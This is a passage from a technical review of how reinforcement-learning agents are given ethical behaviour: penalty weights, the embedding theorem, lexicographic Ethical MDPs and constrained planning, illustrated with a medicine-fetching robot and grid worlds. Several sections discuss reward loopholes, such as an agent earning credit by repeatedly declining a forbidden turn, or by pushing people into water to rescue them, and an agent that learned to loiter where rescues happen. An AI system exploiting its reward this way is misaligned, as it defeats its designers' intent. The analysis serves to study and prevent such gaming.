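$$V_N^{\pi} = \max_{\pi'} V_N^{\pi'} \quad\text{and}\quad V_E^{\pi} = \max_{\pi'} V_E^{\pi'}$$

An ethical policy is ethical-optimal if it has the highest $V_0$ of all ethical policies. The agent thus pursues its task only in ways that leave both ethical values at their maximum.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate this with the Public Civility Game, in which rubbish blocks an agent's path. The agent earns 20 at its goal and loses 1 for every step elsewhere. Throwing the rubbish at another agent has a normative reward of −10, and pushing it into the bin has an evaluative reward of 10. They compare three policies:

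| Policy | $V_0$ (task) | $V_N$ (norms) | $V_E$ (praise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 |
| Break no norm, but don't use the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Put the rubbish in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 |

The figures fit a discount factor of 0.7, with each improvement in conduct delaying the agent's arrival by one step.

Only the policy that uses the bin is ethical by the definition. The policy in the middle row breaks no norm, but it counts as unethical because the agent could have earned more praise. This is hard to reconcile with the philosophical reason for having an evaluative reward. If charity is good but not obligatory, an agent that omits it has done nothing wrong. Yet the definition makes the agent maximise praise before it considers its task. In a pharmacy where some customer always needs help, the robot might never collect the medicine.

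The definition also requires a single policy that is best on both ethical rewards, and there may not be one. Suppose the robot can save a dying pharmacist only by breaking into a locked cabinet. Leaving the cabinet alone is best on the reward for following norms, but breaking in is best on the reward for praiseworthy actions, so no policy is ethical under this definition.

Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2023), in *Processus de décision markoviens éthiques*, object that when no ethical policy exists, the model can rank a policy with many violations and many good deeds the same as one with few of each. For example, normative and evaluative values of −3 and 5 have the same sum as −1 and 3. The objection applies only to the sum $R_N + R_E$, on which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues train the agent, because the separate rewards still distinguish the two policies. Adding the rewards is harmless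 when an ethical policy exists, because only a policy that is best on both can reach the highest possible sum.

Conflicts between norms cause a similar problem. If a robot has promised to be in two places at once, a policy is still ethical under the 2021 definition if it breaks as few promises as possible. Under the 2022 definition, an ethical policy must never incur a normative penalty, so none exists in this case. The 2022 definition assumes that the norms of a moral value don't contradict each other.

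*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) adopts the 2021 definitions. Deschamps and colleagues call the reward in a multi-agent version of the model very simple because it has one task objective and one ethical objective, which is split into norms and praise. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (2026), by Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, extends the approach to several moral values.

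### Counting good and harm

The Ethical MDP, an alternative from Stojanovski and colleagues, attaches ethics to transitions. It begins with an ethical context, which is a list of moral values such as honesty or greed. The designer gives each value a polarity of 1 if it is positive for this agent, −1 if negative and 0 if neutral. Obedience, for example, could be a virtue in one agent and a vice in another.

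Every possible transition then has a moral worth for each value. The worth is 1 if the transition promotes the value, −1 if it demotes it and 0 if the value is irrelevant. Polarity and worth together determine which of four counts goes up:

| | Transition promotes it | Transition demotes it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive value, such as generosity | Good caused | Good undone |
| Negative value, such as greed | Harm caused | Harm repaired |

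The 2023 paper describes demotion as preventing good or harm. In *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards*, Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues (2024) describe demotion as repairing good or harm, but only what the agent itself caused earlier. They leave repairing harm that was already there to future work.

Each count has its own value function. Let $H$ and $\bar H$ be the expected totals of harm caused and harm repaired under a policy, and let $G$ and $\bar G$ be those of good caused and good undone. The planner first finds the policies that minimise

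$$H - \bar H + \epsilon \bar H, \qquad 0 < \epsilon < 1$$

and then, among those policies only, maximises

$$G - \bar G - \epsilon' \bar G, \qquad 0 < \epsilon' < 1$$

This is a lexicographic order. It compares policies on good only when they tie on harm, just as alphabetical order compares words by their second letter only when their first letters match. Stojanovski and colleagues chose it so that an agent would never do harm as a means to a greater good. In the 2023 paper they cite the doctrine of double effect, according to which causing good does not easily justify causing harm.

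### Why repair must not cancel harm

Stojanovski and colleagues' example has one positive value, one negative value and three policies, each of which takes three steps from the same start to the same end. The first step of every policy causes one unit of good and one of harm. The blue policy then causes another unit of good and no more harm. The green policy causes one more unit of each, then repairs one unit of harm. The red policy also causes one more unit of each, then causes a third unit of good.

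| Policy | Harm caused | Harm repaired | Good caused | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Green | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 − 1 + $\epsilon$ = 1 + $\epsilon$ |
| Red | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

The planner ranks blue above green and green above red. Red does the most good, but the planner compares policies on good only when they tie on harm, and no two of these policies do.

Without $\epsilon$, blue and green would both score 1 on harm and 2 on good. More generally, a policy that did harm and repaired all of it would score the same as one that did none, so the agent would have no reason to avoid harm it could repair. The $\epsilon$ keeps a small penalty for every repaired harm.

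The 2023 paper requires only that $\epsilon$ be positive, but $\epsilon$ also needs an upper limit. At $\epsilon = 1$, repairing the damage does not lower the harm score, so green and red are equal on harm and red is preferred because it does more good. At $\epsilon = 2$, green has a harm score of 3, and the agent would score better by leaving the damage unrepaired.

Even a value of $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 doesn't guarantee that the agent causes as little harm as possible. A policy that causes 10 harms and repairs them all scores $10\epsilon$, while a policy that causes one harm and leaves it unrepaired scores 1. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the first policy is preferred because its score is lower, at 0.5. The 2023 paper says that reducing the harm caused matters more than increasing the harm repaired, but the formula trades one against the other at a rate set by $\epsilon$. The designer therefore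 still has to choose a weight between harming and repairing, though not between ethics and the task.

### Planning in three passes

The Ethical MDP of the 2024 paper contains no task reward. In the 2023 paper, Stojanovski and colleagues considered treating success at the task as one more positive value, but since all positive values count equally, the agent might neglect the task for other good deeds. They made the task a third criterion instead. Their algorithm is a form of value iteration, a method that applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values settle:

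1. Compute Q-values for harm, allowing every action, and keep only the least harmful actions in each state.
2. Compute Q-values for good using only those actions, and keep the best of them.
3. Compute Q-values for the task reward using only the actions that remain, and choose the best.

The passes must run in sequence because a Q-value depends on what the agent will do later. If the planner computed all three sets at once, an action could look good because it leads to a later good deed that the harm criterion forbids.

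For the medicine robot, suppose that theft promotes dishonesty and pushing in promotes rudeness, and that these are the only values in its context, both negative. The harm pass removes both actions, and the good pass removes none. In the task pass, queuing returns 8 and declining returns 0, so the robot queues. It goes back to the queue even if it starts at the shelf, where a penalty of 9 did not stop it from stealing. This method uses no penalty weight, and a longer queue never leads the robot to steal.

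### States, duties and exemplary lives

Stojanovski and colleagues wanted one model that could express many ethical theories, so in 2023 they encoded the three that Svegliato and colleagues had studied:

- Their version of divine command theory has a set of forbidden states. Entering or staying in one causes harm, and leaving it prevents harm.
- Prima facie duties become sets of required actions in particular states. Neglecting a duty causes harm, and the agent can't make up for it by performing the duty later.
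- Virtue ethics becomes sets of transitions that a moral exemplar would follow or avoid.

The encoding of virtue ethics shows why moral worth is assigned to transitions. If the agent tries to follow the exemplar and fails by chance, it undoes good but causes no harm. If it deliberately does something else, it undoes good and also causes harm. A planner averages over outcomes, so giving each action its expected score would lead to the same policy. But scores on transitions let a designer state the distinction directly and look for it in a recorded run.

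The encoding of bad examples has a loophole, because an agent that could follow a bad example and deliberately turns away gets credit for preventing harm and causing good, even if it has harmed nobody. A car could lower its harm score by $1 - \epsilon$ each time it returned to a forbidden turning and declined to take it, just as the bicycle earned a reward on every lap. The 2024 rule that an agent can repair only harm it has caused would prevent this, but the state would have to record which harms the agent has not yet repaired.

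Stojanovski and colleagues tested the model in a simulated town taken from Svegliato and colleagues' work. A car makes three journeys, choosing its roads and its speed, and some roads have heavy pedestrian traffic. The "price of morality" is the percentage of task value that the ethical policy loses compared with the best policy without ethics. (It can exceed 100% because values can be negative.)

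| Rule | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid high speed | 25.82% | 26.25% | 34.22% |
| Forbid normal or high speed among many pedestrians | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Forbid both | 36.12% | 36.98% | 43.59% |
| Duty to drive slowly among many pedestrians | 15.47% | 15.98% | 22.46% |
| Avoid motorways and schools | 11.54% | 52.22% | 0% |
| Avoid them, and match speed to pedestrian traffic | 64.38% | 127.73% | 50.28% |

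A rule that doesn't reduce performance by itself can do so when combined with another. Forbidding normal or high speed among pedestrians causes no loss alone, but adding it to the ban on high speed raises the loss on the first journey from about 26% to 36%. Stojanovski and colleagues point out that each rule can change which policy is best under the other.

The paper attributes the zero losses to the rule not excluding the best routes for the task. But the duty to drive slowly among many pedestrians sounds like the same rule, and it results in a loss of 15% to 22%. The two encodings can't have been equivalent, so a designer who moves a rule from states to actions may change what it requires.

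Stojanovski and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages depend on how the task reward was built. They aimed to show that one model could express all these rules, with percentages that follow the same trends as in Svegliato and colleagues' results. The experiment supports that claim, but it doesn't test whether people would find the car's driving more ethical.

### The cost of equal values and strict priority

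The Ethical MDP has an advantage when every option is bad, because it still ranks them and picks the least harmful, whereas strict conditions on the policy may rule them all out. How sensible that ranking is depends on what counts as one unit of harm.

Both papers treat all values as equally important. An agent that can either injure someone or both lie and break a promise will cause the injury, because it counts as one harm instead of two. The choice of which values to list also weights them implicitly. If a designer includes both "dishonesty" and "deceit" as negative values, every lie that promotes both counts twice.

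Other models rank the values. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) sorts an agent's values into priority levels. One of its criteria compares plans by the number of top-level values they satisfy and uses lower levels only to break ties. A higher-level value such as preventing injury could then take precedence over keeping any number of promises.

Stojanovski and colleagues left such a hierarchy to future work. *Un modèle éthique pour les MDP multi-agents*, an undated set of slides by Stojanovski, adds one in a model that covers several agents. Each value has a level and a numerical weight, and an action can promote or demote a value to any degree. In the example, Anna discovers that Bob is lying to Claire. Anna places truth and privacy at the top level, with weights of 2 and 1, and loyalty below them. If telling Claire promotes truth and demotes privacy by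 one unit each, the top level comes to 2 − 1 = 1, so Anna tells her. Bob cares more about privacy than truth, and if Anna takes his values into account, she keeps quiet. An empathy coefficient between 0 and 1 sets how much she considers his values.

This version does not keep the harm-first rule, because good and harm at the same level can offset each other. A designer can restore the rule by putting all the negative values on the top level. But the slides' formula, which subtracts harm from good at each level, has no $\epsilon$. Without discounting, an agent that causes a harm and then fully repairs it scores the same as one that never caused it.

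Putting harm first is also a demanding rule when outcomes are uncertain. If queuing carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of knocking another customer over, the medicine robot stays at home, however badly the patient needs the medicine, unless the designer has labelled leaving the patient without it as a harm. Fetching the medicine may promote a positive value, such as care, but under this rule that can't outweigh even a small risk of harm. Nor would a robot following the rule break a window to rescue a child if it had an alternative that counted as harmless, such as doing nothing.

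A finite penalty weight would let the robot accept the tiny risk, but it might also let the robot steal if the queue were long enough. The lexicographic order works well for prohibitions that no benefit could justify, but poorly for the minor harms and small risks that come with almost any useful activity, unless the designer leaves them out of the counts.

The designer also has to supply all the labels. A 9 by 9 grid with eight moves and five moral values needs 3,240 entries if each action has only one outcome, and more if outcomes are random. The 2023 encodings reduce the work, because a designer can list the forbidden states or required actions and derive the entries from them. Classifiers trained on labelled text, one for each value, could also fill in the table, but it would then contain their mistakes. If a classifier wrongly marks paying at the counter as a harm, the planner will give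 avoiding it absolute priority over the errand, whereas a small penalty would only make the purchase slightly less attractive.

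## How large must the penalty be?

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proved in 2021 that a large enough finite penalty weight can give ethics the same strict priority over the task as a lexicographic order. Others had already added weighted ethical rewards to a task reward, but Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues knew of no such work that guaranteed ethical behaviour. They also cite Vamplew and colleagues' warning that an agent trained on a weighted sum is very sensitive to the relative scale of its rewards.

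### The embedding theorem

The ethical embedding problem is to find weights for the task reward ($R_0$), the reward for violations ($R_N$) and the reward for praiseworthy actions ($R_E$) that make every optimal policy under the combined reward ethical-optimal. A policy is ethical-optimal if it does best on the task among the policies that do best on both ethical rewards. A penalty of exactly 8 isn't enough for the medicine robot, because stealing is then still one of the optimal plans.

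The theorem applies to any model with finitely many states and actions in which at least one ethical policy exists. It says that there is a positive number $w_E$ for which every optimal policy under

$$R_0 + w_E\,(R_N + R_E)$$

is ethical-optimal. One weight is enough for both ethical rewards.

The proof compares policies as the weight $w_E$ rises. An unethical policy has a lower total of $V_N + V_E$ than an ethical one, so raising $w_E$ lowers its value relative to the ethical policy's. Above some weight, its value is always lower. A finite MDP has only finitely many deterministic policies, which choose one fixed action in each state, so there is a largest such weight among the unethical ones. Above that weight, no unethical deterministic policy is optimal. Every finite MDP has an optimal deterministic policy, so that policy must be ethical. All ethical policies have the same ethical values,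 so the optimal ones are those that earn the most task reward.

### What "possible" means

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compare their existence condition to the philosophical principle that "ought implies can". If the designer uses only penalties, the condition always holds, because every finite MDP has a policy that minimises the expected penalty. That minimum can be above zero, as it is for the robot that promised to be in two places at once.

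Adding praise can make the condition fail, for example when the robot can save a dying pharmacist only by breaking into a locked cabinet. A very large weight then makes the robot maximise the sum $R_N + R_E$. If breaking in scores −10, the robot does it when saving her scores 15 but not when saving her scores 5. Raising the weight further changes neither decision, so the designer has to resolve the conflict when choosing the scores.

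### Finding the weight

The algorithm of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues has three steps:

1. Compute the partial convex hull, which is the set of policies that are optimal for at least one positive value of $w_E$.
2. Extract the policies in this set with the highest $V_N + V_E$ in every state. These are the ethical-optimal policies.
3. Find a value of $w_E$ that gives them a higher combined return, in every state, than any other policy in the set.

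The third step is easy once the other two are done. With $n$ policies in the hull and $|S|$ states, it requires solving $n \cdot |S|$ linear inequalities, all in the same unknown.

To illustrate the procedure with the medicine robot, suppose stealing scores −2 and pushing in scores −1. This example is not from the paper.

| Plan | Task return | Ethical score | Combined, $w_E = 1$ | Combined, $w_E = 4$ | Combined, $w_E = 7$ |
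|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take without paying | 16 | −2 | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| Push in and pay | 14 | −1 | 13 | 10 | 7 |
| Queue and pay | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Decline the errand | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot steals when the weight is below 2, pushes in when it is between 2 and 6, and queues when it is above 6. Declining is never the best plan, so it is not in the hull and the algorithm can ignore it. A designer who compared only stealing with queuing would choose a weight just above 4, and the robot would push in. Preventing the minor violation takes a higher weight here because pushing in gains almost as much as stealing for half the penalty.

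A weighted sum can't produce every compromise. If pushing in took 9 steps and had a return of 11, no weight would make it the best plan. The robot would steal at any weight below 4 and queue at any weight above it. This doesn't affect the theorem, because an ethical-optimal policy lies at the end of the hull and is always optimal once the weight is large enough.

### The Public Civility Game

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tried the algorithm on their game about rubbish that blocks an agent's path. The hull contained three policies:

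| Policy | Combined return | Weights at which it is optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish at the other agent | $4.67 - 10\,w_E$ | 0 to 0.24 |
| Break no norm, but don't use the bin | $2.27$ | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Put the rubbish in the bin | $0.59 + 2.4\,w_E$ | 0.7 and above |

The last two policies tie at a weight of exactly 0.7, so the paper suggests 0.71. An agent trained with Q-learning in the resulting environment took the rubbish to the bin on the way to its goal.

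A weight of just over 0.24 is enough to stop the agent from throwing rubbish at anyone, but the weight must rise to about 0.7 before the agent also uses the bin. A designer who thinks that using the bin is admirable but optional could therefore choose a weight between 0.24 and 0.7.

The threshold of 0.7 also depends on how the designer scored the actions. With scores of 1 and −1 instead of 10 and −10, it would be 7. The discount factor affects the threshold too. The agent earns its 10 points only after four steps, by which time a discount factor of 0.7 has reduced them to 2.4. If the three routes stay the same, the threshold for a discount factor $\gamma$ is $2(1-\gamma) + 0.1$, so raising the factor to 0.9 would lower the threshold to 0.3.

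### Gain per violation

When the only ethical reward is a penalty for each violation, the inequalities can be rearranged into a simple rule. This rearrangement is not in the paper. Let $N^\rho$ be the expected number of violations under policy $\rho$, discounted in the same way as the rewards, and let an asterisk mark the ethical-optimal policy. The weight $\lambda$ is large enough if

$$\lambda > \frac{V_0^{\rho} - V_0^{*}}{N^{\rho} - N^{*}}$$

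for every unethical policy $\rho$. In words, the weight must exceed the largest gain in task return per additional expected violation. The medicine robot gains 8 by committing one theft, so its ratio is 8 divided by 1.

The denominator can be much smaller than 1 when a violation is uncertain. Suppose a shortcut gains 2 and causes a violation with probability 0.1. The weight must then exceed 2 / 0.1 = 20.

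| Probability of a violation | Weight needed to rule out a gain of 2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | above 2 |
| 1 in 10 | above 20 |
| 1 in 100 | above 200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | above 2,000 |

The required weight grows without limit as the risk shrinks. The theorem still holds because any finite model has a smallest nonzero risk, but it gives no upper bound on the weight.

Making the penalty larger than anything the agent could earn works when a violation is certain. But a penalty of 21, more than the medicine robot can earn, would not keep it off a shortcut that gains 2 and has a one-in-twenty chance of a violation. A designer can still avoid computing the hull if they can bound both parts of the ratio. If no policy gains more than 20 and every unethical policy adds at least 0.1 expected violations, any weight above 200 is enough.

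Sometimes the sufficient weight is larger than the designer should want. If an errand that gains 8 carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of knocking over another customer, the theorem requires a weight above 8,000. The robot then stays at home, just as it does when avoiding harm has strict priority. Any weight between about 8 and 8,000 makes it queue and pay, which is probably what its owner wanted. That behaviour counts as unethical under the theorem because it doesn't minimise expected violations.

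### Which states must the weight cover?

The medicine robot needs a penalty above 8 at the entrance but above 10 if it ends up at the shelf. The difference between states can be much larger. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis by Lisa Dargasz released in July 2025, applies the embedding algorithm to a small grid world where an agent delivers a package across a bridge. The agent loses points for pushing people off the bridge and earns points for pulling people out of the water.

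The algorithm returned a weight of 0.53 when only the usual starting state was counted, and 3.56, almost seven times as much, when all states were. The increase comes from one state, in which the agent is about to reach its destination but has to turn back to rescue somebody. The reward for delivery is then one step away, while the reward for the rescue is distant and heavily discounted.

Dargasz trained an agent at a weight of 3.45, slightly below the calculated threshold, and started its training runs from random positions. In 1,000 test runs, it always delivered the package and never pushed anyone off the bridge. It also rescued someone in all 874 runs in which somebody fell in. The theorem doesn't guarantee these results, because at 3.45 the optimal policy could still be unethical in the state that needs 3.56.

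The weight of 3.56 is an estimate. The grid had too many states to list by hand, so the program collected them by resetting the world at random and taking random actions. If it missed a state that needs a higher weight, 3.56 is too low.

It is also doubtful whether the existence condition held in this world. The reward for a rescue doesn't depend on how the person got into the water, so in some states an agent could earn more praise by pushing somebody in and pulling them out than by leaving them alone. If so, the policy with the most praise breaks the norm, and no policy is best on both ethical rewards. The trained agent didn't exploit this, but it learned to walk to the place where a person was going to fall in and wait there.

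### When the model changes

The weight depends on the details of the world as well as the norms. When Dargasz had people fall into the water from a bridge instead of the shore, the calculated weight rose from 1.95 to 2.2. In another pair of worlds, she moved a person who was blocking the left of two bridges to the right one, and the weight rose from 1.95 to 2.49.

She concludes that the designer must rerun the calculation for each new world. The smallest sufficient weight does have to be recalculated, but any larger weight also works, so a weight of 2.5 would have covered all four worlds. The agent has to be retrained whatever the weight, because after the dangerous spot moved, the agent that had not been retrained made a rescue in only 61 of the 791 runs in which somebody fell in.

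Some changes to the task reward also raise the threshold. If the medicine robot receives 30 for a delivery instead of 20, the threshold from the entrance stays at 8, because stealing and queuing both end in a delivery. If the reward for each step is −2 instead of −1, stealing returns 12 and queuing returns −4. The best honest plan is then to decline the errand, which returns 0, so the penalty has to exceed 12.

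Recalculation is slow in large models. According to Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, computing a hull of $n$ policies takes on the order of $n \log n$ times as long as ordinary value iteration. Restricting the hull to a single ethical weight saves time by reducing $n$.

The calculation also requires a complete model. Dargasz argues that the calculation can't be applied directly when actions have random outcomes. The theorem does allow random outcomes, because its values are expectations, but the designer then has to know or estimate their probabilities.

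A designer with a complete model may not need a weight, because by the end of its second step the algorithm has found the policy that the agent is supposed to learn. The designer could install that policy directly, or plan for ethics first and the task afterwards, as Stojanovski and colleagues do. The weight is useful when the agent has to learn for itself, using an ordinary learning algorithm that accepts only one reward.

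### Why not choose an enormous weight?

An exact planner behaves the same at any weight above the threshold. In the Public Civility Game, the optimal policy puts the rubbish in the bin whether the weight is 0.71 or 71,000. A learning agent may perform worse when the weight is very large.

Mayoral Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2024), in *An approximate process for designing ethical environments with multi-agent reinforcement learning*, give three reasons to look for the smallest weight that works. Rewards may take resources to provide, a smaller weight changes the original environment less, and very large rewards can destabilise neural networks. This instability arises because training adjusts a network in proportion to its errors, and a huge penalty produces huge errors. Mayoral Macau and colleagues warn that agents may then disregard their own task.

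Even without a neural network, a large penalty can distort learning when violations are rare. In an example constructed for this report, a shortcut gains 2 but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a violation, which carries a penalty of 1,000. The expected penalty is 1, so the shortcut is worth taking. Suppose a Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 has correctly estimated the gain from a trip without a violation at 2 when it has its first violation. Its estimate falls to −98. It would need 38 trips without a violation to make the estimate positive again, but it now takes the shortcut only when it explores. If it explores the shortcut on one visit in a hundred, recovery takes about 3,800 visits.

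Large penalties also make small differences in task reward harder to learn. If a network predicts returns between −2,000 and 20 with an error of 1% of that range, its predictions can be wrong by about 20, which is more than the difference in return between queuing for the medicine and declining the errand. This kind of problem may help explain why Li and colleagues' penalised agents spent so much time waiting.

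The smallest sufficient weight has the opposite drawback, that the right policy returns barely more than the wrong one. With a weight of 0.71 in the Public Civility Game, using the bin returns 2.29 and not using it returns 2.27, so a learner whose estimates are off by about 1% could easily prefer the wrong policy. Q-learning still found the right policy in this small game, but in a larger one it would be safer to set the weight somewhat above the threshold.

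### Several agents

When several agents learn together, the weight that one agent needs can depend on what the others do. Suppose two medicine robots can queue or push in. Pushing in returns 14 before any penalty, whatever the other robot does. Queuing returns 8 if the other robot also queues, but 5 if the other robot pushes in, because the wait is longer.

With a penalty of 7, pushing in returns 7. A robot then does best to queue if the other queues and to push in if the other pushes in. Both robots queuing and both pushing in are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning neither robot can gain by changing its policy alone. If the penalty exceeds 9, queuing becomes a dominant policy, which is best whatever the other robot does.

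The multi-agent version of the embedding process aims for dominant policies, so that each agent has a reason to behave ethically without having to predict what the others will do. It calculates the weight each agent needs when all the others already behave ethically, then gives every agent the largest of these weights. For the two robots, this weight would be just above 6, which would still allow both to push in. The process therefore has to assume that a weight that works among well-behaved agents also works among badly behaved ones. If this holds, and each agent has an ethical policy that is best regardless of what the others do, the guarantee carries over from one agent to many.

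Mayoral Macau and colleagues point out that such assumptions rarely hold in large, realistic environments. The original process also needs agents that can observe everything and learning algorithms guaranteed to find the best policy. The researchers know of no deep reinforcement learning algorithm with that guarantee.

In their own version, they give up the exact guarantee so that they can use deep networks. They first train the agents with a very large ethical weight to obtain a set of policies that put ethics first. They then search for a weight close to the smallest one at which those policies are still nearly an equilibrium, and use that weight in the final environment. The first stage uses the kind of large reward they warn against, although they assume that the task and ethical rewards start out on similar scales.

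Mayoral Macau and colleagues tested this on a game in which agents gather apples and should share them with others in need. The original process had handled only a reduced version of the game. The new process handled the full-sized map with up to five agents, each able to see only part of the map, and they report that the resulting joint policies were ethical.

Instead of the exact guarantee, they aim for an environment with at least one approximately ethical equilibrium, where no agent could improve its ethical return by more than a small amount $\epsilon$ by changing only its own policy. The amount of misconduct this allows depends on the scoring. If each violation scores −1 and there is no discounting, an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 allows each agent one avoidable violation in every ten runs. The definition also allows other equilibria, so the agents could settle into one where they behave badly,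 like the two robots that both push in.

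## Should an ethical rule be a constraint instead of a penalty?

The penalty needed to make an agent obey a norm depends on the task reward, the layout of the world and the behaviour of other agents, none of which affects how wrong the violation is. In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein instead leave the task reward alone and impose ethics as a separate condition on the policy. They object to changing the reward because small changes can cause large and unpredictable changes in behaviour, and because a single number mixes task success with ethics, which may have no common measure.

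The medicine robot has both problems. Raising the penalty for theft from 7.9 to 8.1 changes the robot from always stealing to always queuing. Since every step carries a penalty of 1, a penalty of 8 for theft treats one theft as equivalent to eight steps, which few designers would want to defend.

Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein go further in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, claiming that methods that mix the two kinds of reward, such as Wu and Lin's, can't guarantee ethical behaviour. That may be true of Wu and Lin's penalties, which shrink as the agent improves, but it is too strong in general. The embedding theorem guarantees that some fixed weight is sufficient whenever an ethical policy exists. Well above that weight, small changes have no effect, and the weight no longer sets how much reward would make theft worthwhile.

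The objections to penalties are stronger when the designer wants to give a rule less than absolute priority, for example by limiting how often a minor violation may happen. The exact penalty weight then matters, and sometimes no weight produces the intended behaviour.

### Maximising task value under a moral principle

Svegliato and colleagues divide the system into three parts. The decision-making model is an ordinary MDP for the task and contains no ethics. The ethical context holds the morally relevant information, such as a list of forbidden states. The moral principle $\rho$ takes a whole policy and returns true or false. The planner then solves

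$$\max_\pi V^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(\pi)$$

To do this without testing every policy, it works with occupancy measures. The occupancy $\mu(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later times discounted. The value of a policy is then just the sum of its occupancies multiplied by the rewards, and the planner can look for the best occupancies directly:

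$$\max_\mu \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{a'}\mu(s',a') = d(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a}T(s,a,s')\,\mu(s,a), \qquad \mu(s,a)\ge 0$$

Here $d(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$. The equation sets the visits to each state equal to the starts there plus the later arrivals. Once the planner has the best occupancies, the probability of taking $a$ in $s$ is $\mu(s,a)$ divided by the sum of $\mu$ over all actions in $s$.

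This is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. The designer adds the moral principle as one or more further constraints on $\mu$, and the problem stays linear if those constraints are linear.

Because the principle applies to the whole policy, the planner takes it into account from the first step. Svegliato and colleagues contrast this with ethical governors, modules that check each action just before a robot takes it, which they call myopic. A governor that only blocked the theft could leave the medicine robot walking back and forth between the entrance and the shelf.

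### Three moral principles

Svegliato and colleagues give simplified versions of three ethical theories, each with a linear constraint.

**Forbidden states.** Divine command theory holds that an action is right or wrong because a divine authority commands or forbids it. The corresponding principle lists a set of forbidden states and rules out every action that could lead to one:

$$T(s,a,f)\,\mu(s,a) = 0 \quad \text{for every state } s, \text{ action } a \text{ and forbidden state } f$$

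If a constraint forbids the state "holding unpaid medicine", the medicine robot never steals, however long the queue. But the constraint also rules out any action with even a one-in-a-million chance of reaching a forbidden state, so it suits only outcomes that the agent can avoid with certainty.

**Duties with a tolerance.** The second principle is based on prima facie duties. Each duty $\delta$ that the agent neglects in a state $s'$ has a penalty $\phi(\delta,s')$, and the expected total must not exceed a tolerance $\tau$:

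$$\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\sum_{\delta\ \text{neglected in}\ s'}\phi(\delta,s') \;\le\; \tau$$

The agent never trades these penalties against the task reward, but it does trade them against each other. If lying has a penalty of 1 and injuring someone has a penalty of 5, five lies count the same as one injury in the constraint. The objection about common measures therefore applies within this principle too. The paper also defines the total without discounting but uses discounted occupancies in the constraint. With a discount factor of 0.99, neglecting a duty 70 steps from now uses up only about half as much of the tolerance as neglecting it immediately.

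Virtue ethics judges an action by whether a virtuous person would do it. To make this a constraint, the designer supplies trajectories recorded from moral exemplars, and the agent may take an action in a state only if some exemplar took the same action in that state.

The exemplar principle, which learns from past conduct, is stricter than ethics shaping or constraint inference because it forbids any action that no exemplar took in the same state. If all the exemplars arrived at a pharmacy with a queue, a robot that finds no queue has no approved action, unless the designer describes the two situations as the same state. The principle also checks each step separately, so a robot could satisfy it by following one exemplar behind the counter and another out of the door, a course of action that no exemplar would have taken.

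### The price of morality

The price of morality is the largest difference, over all states, between the value of the best policy without ethics and the value of the best policy that satisfies the principle:

$$\psi = \max_s \left|V^{\pi^*_\rho}(s) - V^{\pi^*}(s)\right|$$

A ban on theft lowers the medicine robot's value at the entrance from 16 to 8, a loss of 8. At the shelf, stealing is worth 17 and going back to queue is worth 7, so the loss is 10. The price of morality is also 10, the same as the penalty needed to prevent theft from every state. They are equal here because each theft is a single, certain violation.

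Nashed and colleagues chose the maximum instead of an average because it is sensitive to outliers, so it reflects the few states where acting ethically reduces the agent's performance most. However, the linear program may not determine what the agent does in those states. If every run starts at the entrance, a robot that always queues never visits the shelf, so every action there has an occupancy of 0, which satisfies the ban on theft. The robot would then have no instructions if somebody pushed it towards the shelf. The designer can prevent this by giving every state a small probability of being the starting state.

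Sometimes no policy satisfies the principle, and the system is then unrealisable. Svegliato and colleagues advise developers to reconsider the system's moral implications when this happens. The developers could then add to the task model, or adjust the ethical context if they judge this safe. Nashed and colleagues see the lack of a solution as a benefit, because it prompts developers to ask whether an autonomous system is the right answer. Developers get no such warning from a penalised agent. For example, if the agent has promised to be in two places at once, it breaks whichever promise carries the smaller penalty.

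The warning is useful at the design stage, but a robot already working in a crowded shop has to do something while its designers reconsider, and even standing still may break a norm. A deployed system therefore needs a fallback, such as the policy with the fewest expected violations.

### Driving simulations

*An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2020) first demonstrated the method on a robot crossing a simulated library. The robot had duties to be quiet and to keep its distance from people. These duties made it take a longer route, which reduced its expected value by 12.7, or 15.2%.

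The 2021 experiments used the three car journeys that Stojanovski and colleagues later reused. On each road the car finds light pedestrian traffic with probability 0.8 and heavy traffic with probability 0.2. It then chooses a low speed (10 mph below the limit), a normal speed (at the limit) or a high speed (10 mph above it). The task reward depends only on time. The table gives the price of morality as a percentage of the value of the best policy without ethics.

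| Principle | Setting | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden states | High speed | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| Forbidden states | High speed, and normal speed in heavy traffic | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Duties | Tolerance 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| Duties | Tolerance 6 | 11.96% | 11.80% | 21.37% |
| Duties | Tolerance 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
| Exemplars | Cautious | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
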